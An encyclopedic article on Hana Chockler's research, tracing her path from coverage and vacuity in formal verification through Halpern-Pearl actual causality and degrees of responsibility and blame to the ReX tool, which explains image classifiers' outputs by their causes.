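# Hana Chockler: from formal verification to causal explanation of AI

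## Her career in Jerusalem, Haifa and London

Hana Chockler is Professor of Computer Science at King's College London, where she studies how to explain what computer systems do by finding the causes of their behaviour. Her main project is ReX (Causal Responsibility-based Explanations), a tool that explains the outputs of AI models. Her King's College London staff profile, *Professor Hana Chockler*, lists her research interests as explainable AI, actual causality, and formal verification and synthesis. She took these up in reverse order. For well over a decade she worked mostly on methods for checking hardware and software, and a problem in that field first led her to the ideas about causation that she now applies to neural networks.

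### Verification and black boxes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a hardware or software system satisfies a stated requirement. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing misses any fault that appears only on inputs nobody tried. The engineer writes the requirement as a specification in a formal language, usually a logic with operators for time such as "always" and "eventually". For a chip on which several processors share one memory, a typical specification would be that whenever a processor requests access, it eventually gets it.

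Model checking automates the proof. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a program called a model checker examines every behaviour this model allows. If a behaviour violates the specification, the model checker returns it as a counterexample, a step-by-step trace to the failure. Otherwise, it usually returns only a "yes".

Chockler's research began with the model checker's bare "yes". In the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London, she traced the practice of "suspecting the positive answer" to industry, where positive answers had often concealed serious bugs in hardware designs. In the memory example, suppose a design mistake stops every processor from making a request. The specification then holds, because it demands something only after a request, and the model checker reports success on a useless chip. Verification engineers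 call this a vacuous pass. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) quotes IBM researchers who reported that, in their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. This is a rule of thumb from one company's hardware projects, but it explains why engineers cared about vacuous passes.

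She now studies a different kind of system. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "peacock" for a photograph or "tumour" for a brain scan. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the network labels most of its example pictures correctly, without writing any rules for recognising a peacock. Such a model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one led to the other. Sometimes the owner keeps the network secret, and sometimes the weights are open to inspection but too numerous to make sense of. Model checking also depends on a formula for correct behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one that picks out exactly the arrangements of pixels that show a peacock, though one can still ask why the model gave a particular picture its label.

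### Jerusalem: the thesis and the talk

Chockler's earliest publications were pure theory. In 2001 she and Uri Zwick published work on how much logical formulas shrink when some of their variables are fixed at random. That year she also began to publish on the problem with positive answers in model checking, which became the subject of her doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her thesis, *Coverage metrics for model checking* (Chockler, 2003), deals with coverage, a measure of how much of a system a specification constrains.

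Her supervisor was Orna Kupferman, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University, according to Chen's (2024) article *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* in the mathematics magazine *Plus*. They kept writing papers together long after the thesis, and the computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Hana Chockler*, lists joint papers from 2001 to 2018. Moshe Vardi, a logician and computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, co-wrote their papers on coverage, published between 2001 and 2006.

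Chockler's research changed direction because of a talk from outside verification, which she heard while still a doctoral student. The speaker was Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University who also works in philosophy. He and Judea Pearl were then developing a definition of an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case. The older test, which goes back to David Hume, counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Chen illustrates the weakness of this test with someone who walks home in the rain and also gets splashed by a passing car. The rain or the splash alone would have left the walker wet, so by Hume's test neither was a cause. Halpern's definition lets one set the car aside first and then ask whether the rain made the difference, which it did.

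Chockler told Chen that as she listened she recognised her own questions, except that hers were about the outputs of computer programs rather than wet clothes. Discovering that these philosophical concepts could be useful was, she said, "a big paradigm shift for me". She worked with Halpern and Kupferman to recast her thesis problem in terms of causes. She and Halpern also defined the degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that is lower when more changes are needed before the outcome depends on the event.

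In 2024, she said of the thesis that "this was already about explaining", because the question had been how to explain a finding of no errors. The title of her paper with Halpern and Kupferman, which they first posted in 2003, the year of the thesis, supports her account. "What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?" is about explaining a positive answer.

She remembers colleagues receiving the idea less well. "No community understood what we were talking about," she told Chen, who dates this to 2002, a lean period for artificial intelligence. The publication dates suggest that the reception varied by field. The paper on responsibility appeared at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in 2003 and in an AI journal the year after. The one on specifications, aimed at people in logic and verification, reached its journal only in 2008. Journals are slow for many reasons, and acceptance by a conference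 does not prove that anyone there took much notice. Still, the AI community published the idea early, even if few people built on it.

Halpern has remained her main collaborator on questions of definition. dblp lists their joint papers from 2003 to 2024, on topics ranging from the computational complexity of determining causes to what counts as an explanation for an image classifier.

### Massachusetts and Haifa

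By 2005 Chockler was working in the United States. *Temporal Modalities for Concisely Capturing Timing Diagrams*, which she wrote with Kathi Fisler, lists her at both the computer science department of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the computer science and AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hardware designers draw timing diagrams to show the order in which signals rise and fall. Chockler and Fisler showed that translating such a diagram into temporal logic can produce an exponentially longer formula. Chockler was still studying the gap between what a designer means and the written specification, but here she approached it from the designer's side.

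She then joined IBM's research laboratory in Haifa as a Research Staff Member in the formal verification group. She also worked in the software engineering department, and stayed in IBM's research division until 2013. At IBM she worked among people who had to deal with vacuous passes every day, and the move suited her temperament. She described herself to Chen as a practical person at heart, drawn to whatever one can build, verify and prove.

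During these years she extended her work on causality to the other result a model checker can return, a counterexample. In 2009 she and four co-authors published a method that uses causes to explain a counterexample by showing an engineer which values in a long trace matter. She also wrote about testing concurrent programs and about PINCETTE, a project on checking changes and upgrades to networked software without verifying all of it again.

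Chockler also began working with Daniel Kroening in this period. Kroening, a specialist in software verification who was then at Oxford and later moved to Amazon, wrote his first paper with her in 2010, on coverage. In 2015 and 2016 they published on statistical fault localisation, which covers techniques that rank the parts of a program by how strongly they are associated with failed runs. In a paper first posted in 2019, they and their co-authors Youcheng Sun and Xiaowei Huang used the same approach to explain neural networks, this time ranking the parts of a picture. Chockler and Kroening's latest joint publication is a journal article on image classifiers from June 2026.

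### King's College London and causaLens

Chockler joined King's as a Lecturer in the Department of Informatics in 2013. She and Georg Weissenbacher edited the two volumes of proceedings for the thirtieth Computer Aided Verification conference, one of the leading meetings in formal verification, held in Oxford in July 2018. Her selection as an editor is strong evidence of her standing in the field. By November 2020 she was a Reader, a British rank roughly equivalent to associate professor.

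In 2021 Chockler added a post in industry at causaLens, a London company that sold what it called causal AI to businesses in finance, energy, telecommunications and other sectors. causaLens (2021) announced on 24 February that she was joining as Principal Investigator to lead one of its research teams. The company argued that ordinary machine learning assumes past patterns will continue, whereas a model of cause and effect can cope when conditions change and can also show users why it recommends something. By its own account, it was building the largest causal AI laboratory in the world.

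Chockler held her post at causaLens alongside her university post at King's, although accounts differ on this and on her company title. An undated causaLens notice described her as "previously an Associate Professor" at King's, which suggests she had resigned, but the February announcement does not include the word "previously". In October 2022, FMCAD's *Invited Talks and Tutorials* (2022), the speakers' page of a conference on formal methods in hardware and system design, listed her as both Principal Scientist at causaLens and Reader at King's. She was therefore Principal Investigator when she joined the company and Principal Scientist later. She has since left the company, as CHAI Hub lists her as a former Principal Scientist.

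Some of her papers from this time are plainly related to the company's business. She worked with Steven Kleinegesse and Andrew Lawrence on building experts' knowledge into causal discovery, the task of inferring from data which variables influence which. She and a larger group applied causal discovery to TOPCAT, a trial of the drug spironolactone in patients with heart failure whose hearts still pump with normal strength. The group derived a causal diagram relevant to whether the trial's results carry over from one region to another. A third paper examined whether people in different groups must make equal efforts to get the same decision from an algorithm, and applied its method to German credit data.

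causaLens' *Causal Reasoning Lab* also counts among the company's research several papers that she wrote with academic colleagues, on discrimination, on image classifiers and on harm. The work on harm brought in Sander Beckers, a researcher on causation who works between philosophy and AI. He, Halpern and Chockler published together from 2022 to 2024.

### Public programmes and the professorship

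Two British research programmes have funded much of her recent work, both with the aim of putting causal reasoning to practical use. The first, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, concerned the safety and reliability of machines that act without constant human control. King's College London's *King's expertise in causal reasoning furthering research in Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported that she was leading the university's part in the programme's node on governance and regulation, under the overall direction of the University of Edinburgh. Her part of the project was to give regulators and developers a way to trace the chain of human, institutional and technical causes behind an unwanted outcome. She hoped that a computable measure of responsibility would let regulators predict the effect of a change in the rules.

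She was also one of ten co-investigators at King's, under Luc Moreau, in the programme's central hub, led by the University of Southampton. The project ran from September 2020 to August 2024 with £2,167,330 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*. Smaller amounts came from a Royal Society International Exchanges Grant and a Google Faculty Award.

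The second programme, also led by Edinburgh, is medical. King's College London's *King's part of £80 million boost in AI research* (2024) announced on 6 February that the university would take part in the hub for Causality in Healthcare AI with Real Data (CHAI), one of nine new AI research hubs across the country. Existing medical software mostly finds correlations, for example between features of a scan and the presence of a tumour. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what a given drug or operation would do for a patient with a particular history, and the hub aims to develop methods that can answer such questions. Chockler leads its London branch and is responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion across the hub. At the launch she said that causal AI could estimate "potentially dangerous 'what-if' scenarios" for clinicians, though this was an aim, as the work had not yet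 started.

King's still described her as a Reader in that announcement. Chen's article of 3 September 2024 calls her a professor, so she was very probably promoted between the two dates.

Her closest collaborator at King's is now David Kelly, a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate from University College London. King's College London's *Dr David Kelly* identifies him as the chief developer of ReX, and he and Chockler have published together since 2023. She heads the group that builds the tool, and its members have extended it from photographs to three-dimensional brain scans and light spectra that laboratories can use to diagnose diseased tissue.

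In 2026 Chockler and Kelly wrote a paper with Khen Elimelech, who leads the Autonomous Robots Lab at King's, on explaining the failures of AI-driven physical systems, with self-driving cars as the test case. CHAI Hub also lists Moshe Vardi as an author, two decades after his last paper with Chockler on coverage.

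## From coverage of specifications to degrees of responsibility

### What a successful check leaves open

Chockler's early papers with Kupferman and Vardi start from the problem that a system may pass model checking because its specification requires too little. An engineer who specifies only half of what a chip must do gets the same passing result as one who specifies all of it.

Coverage is a way to look for requirements missing from a specification. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers plant small faults, called mutations, in a program to see whether their tests catch them. A model checker works on a graph of states, each labelled with the facts that hold in it, such as "a processor requests the memory" or "a processor receives it" (a grant). To measure coverage, one flips a single fact in a single state and runs the check again. The specification covers that state if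 the change makes it fail. Otherwise, the state is uncovered, and the designers could have got that detail wrong without the check catching it. Hoskote, Kam, Ho and Zhao brought the idea into model checking in 1999, and Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi generalised it two years later. Many uncovered states suggest that the specification lacks requirements or that the system has unnecessary parts.

A coverage test changes the system, whereas a test for vacuity, the problem that IBM's engineers kept running into, changes the formula. The useless chip on which no processor ever makes a request satisfies "every request is eventually granted" vacuously. Replacing "granted" with something impossible exposes this, because the chip still passes. A specification can pass a vacuity test and still have poor coverage. In a system that does receive requests, "every request is eventually granted" may hold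 non-vacuously without constraining what a processor does with the memory once it has access.

### Two grants for one request

Mutation fails as a test of coverage when a system does something twice. Suppose a system responds to one request with two grants, in separate states. If either grant is removed, the other still answers the request, so neither state counts as covered, even though the specification depends on having at least one of the grants.

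In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman traced the fault to the notion of cause behind the test. Checking whether the result would change if one fact were different is Hume's test, which fails here as it did for the walker soaked by both the rain and a passing car. They instead counted a state as a cause if one can first alter some other states without breaking the specification, and then altering this state as well does break it. Once the second grant is removed, satisfying the specification depends on the first, so the first is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Each needs one preparatory change, which gives it a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

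In the worked example, three grants follow a request, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Another state in the same system, whose grant plays no part in satisfying the specification, has a degree of 0. Mutation coverage counts all four as uncovered.

Engineers interpret the degrees according to what they are building. Low degrees usually suggest an incomplete specification (perhaps it should have required exactly one grant per request) or wasteful design. But an engineer building a fault-tolerant system duplicates parts on purpose and worries about high degrees, since a degree of 1 marks a single point of failure. Chockler and colleagues suggest that such an engineer might require every state's degree to be at most 1/3, so that each state has at least two backups.

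Hoskote's group had already tried another repair, counting only the first grant after a request. This is also a judgement about causes, like saying that when two children throw rocks at a bottle, the child whose rock hits first broke it.

### Actual cause, condition by condition

The rock-throwing story comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so by Hume's test her throw was not a cause, which hardly anyone believes.

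Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 to deal with such cases. It requires a causal model, a set of variables with equations that say how each one's value depends on the others. Given the model and what actually happened, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets the following conditions:

- AC1: the event and the outcome both really happened.
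- AC2(a): there are other variables W, and values for them, such that changing X while W has those values makes the outcome disappear. This imagined setting of W is the contingency.
- AC2(b): under the same contingency but with X left at x, the outcome still occurs, even if one puts any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
- AC3: the cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" would qualify.

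Nearly all the difficulty lies in AC2. Clause (a) allows one to hypothetically remove whatever masks the effect of X, and clause (b) limits this. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl tightened (b) by requiring that the outcome also still occur if one makes only some of the changes in the contingency.

A crude model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters, which it does if either throws. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy, so the definition counts her throw as a cause. But the model treats the two children identically, so Billy's throw also counts as a cause. To distinguish them, the model needs two more variables, "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", with an equation by which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit. Suzy's throw is still a cause. If Suzy does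 not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy, as (a) requires. But (b) allows "Billy's rock hits" to be reset to its actual value, which is no. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw fails (b) and is not a cause.

Crediting only the first grant after a request works the same way if the model includes extra variables that record which grant came first. Two people can therefore agree on the definition and the facts but disagree about causes because they use different models. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because the dispute becomes one about which model better represents the world. This defence is reasonable for a circuit, where the wiring determines most of the equations, but less convincing where nobody knows the equations.

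### Degrees of responsibility and of blame

Actual causation is all or nothing. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, just as each of the six is when he wins 6–5. Chockler and Halpern wanted to capture the sense that a voter matters more in the close election. They defined the degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the event alone would change the outcome. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

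For a given voter's choice to decide the 11–0 election, five of the others must first switch sides, making it 6–5. So N = 5 and the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election no one else has to switch, so N = 0 and each of the winner's voters has degree 1. In a 1001–0 election, each voter's degree is 1/501.

The rock-throwing example is less straightforward. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 in their introduction, because her throw becomes decisive after one change, removing Billy's throw. Later, in the model with the extra variables, she gets 1, because her throw is decisive if Billy still throws and "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value of no. This changes nothing from what really happened, so N = 0. They concede that the resulting scenario is odd, since Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses even though Suzy doesn't throw. If one bans such scenarios, her degree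 goes back to 1/2.

They acknowledge other limits. A lone voter in a 1–0 election and one of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second could reasonably say that many others share the responsibility. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their other example does not quite work. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999, collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and propose weighting the variables to make the first person more responsible. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their own definition both people have degree 1, and weighting the variables does not change that.

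All of this assumes complete knowledge of the facts. To account for what a person could have known, Chockler and Halpern define a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility. For each situation the person considered possible before acting, one multiplies the degree of responsibility by the probability the person gave to that situation, then adds up the results.

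Their example, which comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. If the man with the live bullets were certain that he had blanks, he would still have degree of responsibility 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

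Blame can also be computed from what somebody ought to have known. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it kills patients with high blood pressure has no blame given what he believed, but considerable blame given what he would have believed had he read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. Chockler later pointed out that the notion of blame has no natural use in verification, because the engineer already has both the model and the specification.

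### Halpern's revision

The definition of cause changed, and the degree of responsibility had to change with it. One problem case for the earlier versions is an election in which candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. Only A's voters are causes of the victory, as expected. But if a third candidate, C, runs and gets no votes, B's two voters also become causes of A's victory. The reason is that if eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have had 9 votes, B 2 and C 8. If one of B's voters had then also switched to C, A would only have tied.

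*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) rules out such imagined switches by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. B's voters then no longer count as causes. Suzy's throw still does, because if "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value, no, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. The change also makes clause (b) redundant.

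The revision has a drawback in familiar cases. If the other ten votes stay as they were, switching one vote does not change an 11–0 result, so no single voter is a cause any longer. The cause is now a group of six voters, and each of them is only part of it. The degree of responsibility therefore needs a new formula. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) give it as 1/k, where k is the smallest possible sum of the number of variables in a cause that includes the event and the number of variables that must be held fixed.

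Overturning the 11–0 vote requires six voters to switch together, since five switches still leave a 6–5 win. Nothing has to be held fixed, so k = 6 + 0 and the degree is again 1/6. At 6–5 one voter is enough, so k = 1 and the degree is 1. The two grants form one cause with two members, and each keeps its 1/2. The formulas give different results for Suzy in the fuller model. Her throw is one variable and "Billy's rock hits" is a second that must be held fixed, so k = 2 and she gets 1/2 without ruling out odd scenarios. The older form is still in use. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies it to a classifier's input features.

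### Why nobody computes the exact number

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that deciding whether an event is a cause, under the 2001 definition, is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values. This means that one can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and a method that did would lead to quick methods for all other problems whose answers are quick to check. When variables can have more values, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level up, where even checking a proposed answer can require solving an NP problem. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern proved that computing a degree of responsibility is as hard as answering a short series of such questions. The series is short because each answer can halve the range of possible degrees.

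Deciding causality is harder under the 2005 definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, found that it requires answering a Σ₂ᵖ question (does this set of variables meet AC2?) and one of the opposite form (does every smaller set fail?). They defined a new family of complexity classes to classify the problem, and published a journal version in 2017. Halpern's revision lowers the complexity of both questions by one level, which he lists among its merits. Alechina and colleagues proved that determining responsibility is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general under the revised definition, though it can be computed quickly for team plans in which each step's requirements can be met in only one way.

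For verification, Chockler and colleagues proposed checking only whether a degree of responsibility reaches a cut-off, since an engineer seldom needs to know whether it is 1/40 or 1/41. Checking whether it is at least 1/3 only requires trying every set of up to two preparatory changes. In a circuit with 1,000 inputs, that takes about half a million evaluations, which is feasible, whereas trying every set of the other 999 inputs would take 2⁹⁹⁹. The alternative is to accept an approximate answer, as Chockler did in the tools she helped to build at IBM. Other researchers are still working on the problem, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) presents approximate algorithms with adjustable precision.

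### Causes in the engineer's tools

The first application concerned symbolic trajectory evaluation, a method for checking very large circuits. To save effort, it marks most points in the circuit as "unknown". Often too much is unknown for the output to have a definite value, and an engineer who knows the circuit well must fill in points by hand and try again until it does. In 2008 Chockler, Orna Grumberg and Avi Yadgar automated this refinement. Their program estimates each point's degree of responsibility for the output and fills in the points with the highest degree first. They built it into Intel's verification framework, where, Chockler reports, it did better than refinement by hand. A rough estimate is good enough, because a mistake in the ranking slows the check but does not make its result wrong.

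The work on counterexamples, published in 2009 and in a journal in 2012, addresses a more everyday problem. The trace that leads to a failure may run over many clock cycles and signals, and the verification engineer must first find where in it the specification failed. Chockler and her co-authors treat the value of each signal in each cycle as a variable and look for the causes of the failure, which the tool marks as red dots on the timing diagram. The tool needs only the trace and the specification, both far smaller than the system, so it works with any model checker and also on traces from simulation. It goes through the trace once and computes an approximate set of causes, which by Chockler's account matches the true set on all but contrived examples. IBM made the tool part of RuleBase, its hardware verification platform, a rare industrial use of a definition from the philosophy of causation.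 Chockler says that users relied on it extensively, though this is a developer's testimony and not a measurement of debugging time saved.

In two papers, published in 2010 and 2012, Chockler returned to plain mutation coverage with Daniel Kroening and Mitra Purandare to make it practical. A naive implementation runs a new check for every mutation. When a model checker proves that a specification holds, it can also produce an invariant, which describes a set of states that the system never leaves and in which nothing goes wrong. They reused this invariant on the mutated systems. If it still works for a mutated system, the specification still holds and no new proof is needed. They also reused counterexamples. If a counterexample found for one mutation also shows that the specification fails under another, the second mutation doesn't need a new check either.

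### Responsibility without intention

The definitions of "responsibility" and "blame" arguably leave out most of what makes these words moral. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the definitions deliberately ignore a person's intentions and the alternative actions open to them. President Truman, they write, was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether he acted wrongly one must also ask what else he could have done and what would have followed.

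The objection matters when the variables include people, but not when they are circuit states or image pixels, which have no intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) in effect accept it in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They add a utility function, which records how much the person values each outcome, and use it to define intention and blameworthiness. The degree of responsibility is then only one part of a moral judgement.

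The formula also has a problem when one person acts more than once. If undoing a bad outcome would mean changing many of that person's actions, the formula gives each of those actions a low degree, so people could reduce their responsibility by misbehaving more often. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes a family of measures that prevents this and also considers how many causes a person takes part in.

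One experiment tested whether people assign responsibility in anything like this way. Participants played a game in teams. Each counted the triangles in an image, and the team won or lost depending on the combined accuracy of its members' counts. Afterwards they rated each player's responsibility for the result. According to Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Chockler–Halpern measure predicted the ratings better than either Hume's test or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. Chockler claims only that the measure matches people's judgments qualitatively.

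Later experiments found differences between this definition and people's judgments. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people blamed a team member more when a partner whose success was useful only together with that member's had succeeded than when a possible substitute had. Blame also varied with the ways in which a person could have made a difference, whereas 1/(N+1) depends only on the one that requires the fewest changes. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) points to a deeper mismatch, since people sometimes hold a person responsible even when their contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome. The definition gives that contribution a degree of responsibility of 0 if no contingency would have made it matter.

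## Explaining the outputs of AI models by their causes

### From program lines to pixels

Statistical fault localisation is a debugging technique that ranks program lines by how often each one runs in failing and in passing tests. Wong-II, one of the simplest of more than a hundred ranking formulas, subtracts the number of passing tests that ran a line from the number of failing tests that ran it, so a line that ran in nine failing tests and two passing ones scores 7. In 2015 Chockler and Kroening, with Landsberg and Lewis, studied formulas that are guaranteed to find the fault when a program has only one.

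Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, applied these formulas to pictures. Their tool, DeepCover, makes 2,000 copies of a picture, masks random pixels in each with a background colour, and has the classifier label every copy. Copies that keep the original label count as passing tests and the rest as failing. DeepCover then counts how often each pixel was visible or masked in the two groups and uses the formulas to rank the pixels from these counts. Starting from a fully masked picture, it restores pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

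DeepCover explained one photograph, which a classifier had correctly labelled "cowboy hat", by pointing to the wearer's face. To test the tool against a known answer, the group pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 unrelated pictures, which the classifiers labelled "red panda". DeepCover's top pixels matched the pasted part in 76.7% of pictures, against 70.7% for the next best tool. Under a stricter standard for a match, however, DeepCover scored 9.8%, while another tool, RISE, scored 25.7%.

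DeepCover ranks pixels by association across random masks. The group later replaced the counts used for this ranking with an estimate of each pixel's degree of responsibility, and DeepCover became ReX.

### ReX on a picture with four parts

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026) is the main account of ReX. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for the classification. This means that the classifier still returns the original label when every other pixel is masked, and that no smaller part of the set is enough. In the very simple causal model behind this definition, each pixel is a variable with two values, visible or masked, and one further variable records whether the label is still the original one.

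ReX first cuts the picture at random into four rectangles. Suppose the picture shows a peacock, with the head in part A, the neck in B, grass in C and the tail in D, and the classifier returns "peacock" whenever D is visible or A and B are both visible. There are 15 ways to leave at least one part visible, and ReX queries the classifier on all of them except the whole picture, which has already been classified. Ten of the 15 give "peacock", namely the eight that include D, plus AB and ABC. The other five, A, B, C, AC and BC, do not.

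A part's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it and would not be sufficient without it. D is sufficient alone, so it scores 1. A and B are sufficient together but not separately, so each scores 1/2. C scores 0 because every sufficient set that contains it would still be sufficient without it.

These are not the scores that Chockler and Halpern's original formula gives for the whole picture. There, D would score only 1/2, since hiding D changes the label only after one has hidden A or B. ReX measures responsibility from the opposite end, starting with a blank picture and asking what brings the label back. (The journal article's pseudocode still prints a formula of the older kind, but its definition and worked examples follow the newer one.)

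To refine the result, ReX by default keeps only the smallest combination that passed, here D, cuts it into four and repeats the procedure. If A and B together had been the only combination to pass, ReX would have refined A while leaving B visible, then B while leaving A visible. Refinement stops when a part has fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts score the same. Because the result depends on where the first cuts fall, ReX repeats everything from 20 random starting partitions and combines the scores into a map of responsibility. Finally, it starts with a blank picture and restores pixels in descending order of score until the label returns, which for the peacock might happen after a few spots on the tail.

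On a real photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the first round produced only a crude map. After 100 rounds, the highest scores were around the rear tyre, which was sufficient on its own for the classification "bus". The front tyre was sufficient only together with a sliver of the rear one.

### How it compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX against eight other tools on three classifiers and four sets of pictures. Most of the other tools produce a heat map of important pixels, so the group ran ReX's last step on every tool's pixel ranking and compared the sizes of the resulting explanations. The table gives the average share of the picture that each tool's explanations covered on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the picture, RISE averages over random masks, and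 KernelSHAP estimates each part's contribution by a method from game theory. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX had the smallest explanations on all four sets of pictures and all three classifiers. The article's headline average of 3% to 5% of the picture does not hold for ViT, for which ReX's explanations took up 14% to 22%. ReX took about six seconds per picture, compared with about four for Grad-CAM including the extraction step.

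Comparing explanations by size suits ReX, which is built to find small sets, and Sun and colleagues had already pointed out that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. The group also laid black patches over ImageNet pictures where they did not change the label. On ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation fell outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. On one set of pictures with human-drawn outlines of the main object, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the outline, twice the share of the next best tool. On another such set, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX.

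ReX did worse on deletion, a common test that removes pixels in order of rank and scores a tool higher the faster the classifier's confidence falls. Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion penalises a tool for finding several explanations in one picture. The reply is sound for pictures like their example, a starfish with four explanations, where removing one leaves three that still support the label.

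### The match with Halpern's definition

Halpern's definition of an explanation has a sufficiency clause and a necessity clause. The first requires that fixing the facts in the explanation produces the outcome in every situation under consideration, and the second requires that at least one of those facts is part of an actual cause of the outcome. No smaller set of facts may satisfy both clauses.

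Chockler and Halpern (2024) proved in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that the necessity clause follows from the other conditions under certain assumptions. For an image, these are that no pixel influences another, that every combination of pixel values can occur, that the output depends directly only on the pixels, and that some change to the pixels would change the output. One can then find an explanation by searching for a minimal sufficient set, without identifying actual causes. Halpern, who had also discussed the core ideas of ReX with the group, died in February 2026.

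*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) cites this paper as proof that ReX's definition is equivalent to Halpern's. The theorem in the version posted in January 2024 proves less than that. Halpern's definition requires an explanation to be sufficient in every situation considered, which for a picture could mean every way of partly covering it, whereas ReX tests only the situation in which everything outside the explanation is masked.

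The difference matters because showing more of a picture can change its label. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small patch of a ladybug photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the whole photograph is again labeled "ladybug". They proved that a stricter kind of explanation, which has to work under every mask in a chosen set, matches Halpern's definition. For the explanations ReX normally computes, the journal article proves only that, if a blank picture gets a different label, masking the explanation's pixels is an actual cause of the blank picture not getting the original label.

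### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

A sufficient set of pixels may leave out much of what the classifier used. In the peacock picture, D is sufficient for the label, but masking D does not change the label, because A and B are still visible. Kelly and Chockler call a minimal set necessary if masking it, with the rest of the picture visible, changes the label. Masking A and D together does this, and the set is also sufficient because it contains D. A minimal set that is both necessary and sufficient is a complete explanation.

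They also took the classifier's confidence into account. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the sufficient pixels alone the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Across their tests, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the picture, while complete explanations that also reproduced the original confidence averaged about 53%. The small patches in ReX's main results are enough to make the label the top choice, often by a narrow margin, but much of the remaining picture may still affect the classifier's confidence.

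Masking a complete explanation and classifying the rest of the image can also be informative. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the explanation's pixels lay around the muzzle, and without them ResNet50 returned "guenon", another monkey. ResNet50 evidently used the muzzle to tell the two apart.

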